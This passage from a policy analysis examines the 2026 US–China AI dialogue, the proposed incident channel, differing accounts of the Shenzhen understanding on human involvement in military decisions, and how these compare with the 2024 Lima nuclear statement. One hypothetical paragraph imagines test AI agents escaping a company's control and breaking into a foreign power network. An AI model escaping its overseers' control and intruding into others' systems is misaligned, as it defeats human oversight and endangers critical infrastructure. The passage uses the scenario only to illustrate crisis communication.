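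As the visit ended, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents" in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of any kind, so the dialogue is not limited to systems that surpass humans. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two results but called the technology AI. Hours before the American announcement, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) had described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The agreement that followed committed the two sides only to exchange views and set up a channel.

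ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly. Washington wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". Beijing wrote that they had agreed to establish it and would hold the exchange "in November 2026". Both called this the "next" exchange, so they apparently counted the conversation at the September trade talks as the first.

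The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government kept using "artificial intelligence" in its own text. In November, Xinhua's Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting used "super intelligence" (超级智能) when it summarised Trump's remarks and the ordinary word for AI (人工智能) when it summarised Xi's. The name itself matters little, but China did not follow the reported agreement in its own documents, which is a reason for caution about later agreements that only American officials have described.

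It was also unclear which Chinese ministry was in charge of the intergovernmental AI dialogue with the United States. On 28 September, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue and other channels, and stressed the central role of the United Nations in governing AI (Xinhua's Japanese service). On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning, another ministry spokesperson, when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking "the competent Chinese authorities", according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. This suggests the Foreign Ministry was not running the dialogue, whereas in 2024 the nuclear sentence had probably gone through Foreign Minister Wang Yi.

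### What the incident channel could do

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two countries would compete but also had to reduce shared risks and avoid misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). They would also create a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

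Suppose an American company is testing AI agents, and some of them escape its control and break into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to the United States and suspect the US government. Through the channel, American officials could explain that the intrusion was an accident, share what they know about the agents and help to stop them. Even a partly credible explanation could give the Chinese government a reason to investigate before retaliating.

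A false missile warning would be much harder to handle. If Chinese software mistook an American satellite launch for an attack, Chinese officers might have only minutes to ask what had happened. Someone with access to American launch data would have to be available at any hour to answer, and the officers would need a quick way to pass the answer to their leaders. A channel between economic ministries would probably be too slow.

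The two governments have not said whether a false warning would count as an incident. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The threshold for an alert was also unclear. A high threshold would let a government stay silent about an embarrassing accident, while a low one would produce so many alerts that officials might miss an important one.

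### Shenzhen: four accounts of one day

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during that year's Asia-Pacific summit, and held a three-way meeting with Putin later that day. The public record of what they agreed about AI and nuclear weapons comes from four sources, which are not entirely consistent.

In China's official account, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The account presents this as Xi's own view. The only new joint result it reports is an agreement to draw up an action plan for the "constructive" relationship. It does not mention military operations or nuclear weapons. The Chinese-language version adds that communication between the two countries'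 "teams" must keep up with the leaders, which at least acknowledges that working-level follow-up is needed.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had talked about SI, agreed that they both had a strong interest in it, and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He did not identify any guardrails in the interview, and added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On the same day, he said that he opposed strong regulations to control SI.

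Bessent was much more specific the next day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He called the agreement very important and said that competition over AI would not affect it (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

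The Chinese readout neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's account, since a government that wants AI to stay under human control could also agree that humans should take part in major military decisions. Xi may have said something close to what Bessent reported, and Chinese officials may have left it out because they thought the general line covered it. Or Bessent may have reported a loose exchange about human control as a firmer commitment. Trump's remark that they did not define the guardrails makes the second possibility more likely, though he could have been referring to safeguards in general.

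Both governments published versions of the Lima sentence that outsiders could compare, but for Shenzhen they have only several phrases from one American official's television interview. Nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in the TechRadar article *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

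The fourth account is the written declaration from the meeting with Putin. The three presidents reaffirmed "that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The declaration does not mention AI. On 19 November, therefore, the official Chinese texts covered human control of AI and nuclear war in separate documents, whereas the Lima statement had put them in one sentence.

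### How the Shenzhen wording compares with Lima's

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Shenzhen, in the Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions, or "major" military operations | AI in general |
| Human role | "Control" | A human "involved" | "Human control" |
| Nuclear weapons named | Yes | No | No |
| Who reported it | Both governments | One American official | China, as Xi's own remark |

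Bessent's version covers far more operations than the Lima sentence. It applies to major military operations, which include nuclear attacks, although he did not name them, and conventional ones. This matters because one serious criticism of the Lima statement is that it does nothing about AI pushing a conventional war towards nuclear use.

However, Bessent used at least two different limits. "Any military decisions," read literally, would rule out a ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile because a sailor would react too slowly. Neither navy is likely to accept that. Covering only "major" operations is more plausible, but it is unclear which operations would count. For example, a cyberattack on a satellite could cause little physical damage and still blind an early-warning system.

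"Involved" is also weaker than "control". An officer who starts an operation is involved in it, even if software then chooses every target. Suppose again that AI-controlled drones destroy a nuclear command bunker in a war over Taiwan. Bessent's rule applies to this attack, although the Lima statement does not. But the attacker could satisfy the rule by pointing to the general who launched the drones. The rule would prevent the strike only if a human had to approve that particular target, and Bessent did not state that requirement.

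Bessent's wording, like the Lima sentence, does not address a president who believes a false warning and orders a launch. His rule may be easier to satisfy than the Lima sentence when a leader switches on a retaliation system in advance, because a government could say that the leader was involved in activating it. Critics would have a better reply under the Lima sentence, because a leader who may be dead when the missiles launch is hardly controlling the decision.

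The Shenzhen understanding is therefore broader than the Lima statement but less useful as a commitment on nuclear weapons. An American diplomat who wanted to hold China to human control over nuclear use would still do better to quote the 2024 text, which China published itself. If Beijing confirmed Bessent's version in writing, the newer understanding would be more useful, especially for conventional war.

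### The promised nuclear dialogue

The three-power declaration could restart discussion of nuclear risks, which China had largely ended when it suspended arms control talks with the United States in 2024. China has now promised that the three countries "will conduct" a dialogue. This promise is firmer than a principle about nuclear war because anyone can see whether the meetings take place. It also avoids China's main objection to arms control because it would not limit anyone's arsenal.

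The leaders set no timetable, though, and announced no negotiations on reducing weapons. Wang Yi said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level, but he was speaking about the summit as a whole. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the line on nuclear war but told Reuters that "we need much more than rhetoric". Croucher (2026) was harsher in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, published in Newsweek, pointing out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made the same vow in 1985. The leaders of all three countries had also endorsed it in January 2022.

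Adding Russia could help talks on AI in one respect, because Beijing would no longer risk friction with Moscow by dealing with Washington alone. But Russia would then have a say in the wording, and it objects to leaving "human control" undefined. If the three governments discussed AI in nuclear command, they might have to agree on definitions that Washington and Beijing avoided in 2024.

### The November session and the Miami summit

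Both governments had said the AI dialogue would meet again in November, but it is uncertain whether it did. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the session as due. Bessent had said a week earlier that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so officials could have held the session there, though the presidents' own talks would not count as a session of experts. The Chinese readouts name four senior officials who joined Xi in Shenzhen, including Wang Yi and He Lifeng. None of the four was a military officer, but the list was not complete.

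The expected agenda is better documented than the meeting. In his November speech, Bessent mentioned testing models, human judgement and serious incidents. He did not list nuclear command, and his responsibilities at the Treasury make it an unlikely subject, though it could have come up under human judgement. CBS News reported in September that military talks between the two countries were also continuing. Officers would be better placed to discuss launch decisions, if their governments asked them to.

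The AI talks have at least continued despite disputes that might once have stopped them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. China had used the 2024 Geneva talks to complain about such restrictions, and had suspended arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. This time Xi still met Trump and called for more coordination on AI safety. But he was hosting the summit, so this is weak evidence that China would send experts to a lower-level meeting after a similar dispute.

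Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected the unresolved issues there to include tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. As of 5 December, the two governments had not published a joint text of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. A sentence on it in both countries' Miami readouts would show whether China accepts Bessent's version.

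### Judging the channels as confidence-building measures

Lonergan, writing for War on the Rocks two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, argues that the new dialogue and channel should be judged not as arms control but as confidence-building measures, by whether they make the two rivals more transparent to each other. They would fail as arms control because they do not limit what either country may build, and neither government can punish or even detect a violation.

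She argues that both countries are competing hard for military advantage from AI, so neither will accept limits that might leave it behind. But both also worry about accidents and miscalculation, particularly where AI might influence nuclear decisions. In her view, confidence-building measures suit this situation because they don't restrict the competition. A phone call about a runaway AI system, for example, can stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack without changing which country has the better models.

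The Cold War offers some support. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which messages between Washington and Moscow took hours, the two governments set up a direct hotline in 1963. In 1972, they agreed on rules for encounters between their warships and aircraft at sea. Neither measure reduced their arsenals, but both remained useful when relations were bad. Kelly and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology in California, similarly want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before the first AI crisis, since officials who have never spoken will find it hard to trust each other during one.

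Unlike the Lima promise, which nobody can check, a working channel would also let each government see whether the other answers, how long it takes, and whether its explanations turn out to be true. A history of honest alerts about minor incidents would make a warning in a serious crisis more believable.

Existing US–China hotlines have a less encouraging record. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister. The equipment worked, but Beijing declined. Chinese leaders may refuse calls to show displeasure, whereas American officials tend to think calls matter most in a crisis. A new channel for AI would not remove this difference.

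A navy usually knows where its ships are, but a government may learn of an AI accident only when a private company reports it, perhaps weeks later. The government may not know whether the model made a mistake or a criminal was using it. An alert could also reveal a weakness to a competitor or give it grounds for blame. Lonergan notes that Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins", and leaders who believe this will be reluctant to tell their main rival that one of their systems has failed.

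China may also be reluctant because it has the smaller nuclear force, and transparency would reduce the uncertainty that helps protect it. Beijing could therefore agree to discuss civilian AI accidents but still refuse to describe its early-warning software. The channel might then work well for cyberattacks but do nothing about the danger that the Lima statement addressed.

These problems do not defeat Lonergan's argument, since a measure that does not set back either side's weapons programmes is worth trying even if it often fails. But she requires a confidence-building measure to give each rival information about the other, which is a demanding standard for what the two governments have done so far. China's notice of its September 2024 missile test clearly met it. The September 2026 dialogue may have met it too, if the negotiators exchanged real information about testing or accidents. An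 understanding that only one side has described reveals much less, because the other side's silence leaves its intentions as unclear as before.

The channel could still become relevant to nuclear weapons if the two countries followed Chatham House's advice to prepare for AI emergencies together. For a false missile warning, that would mean connecting the channel to the officers who watch the radar screens and practising with them.
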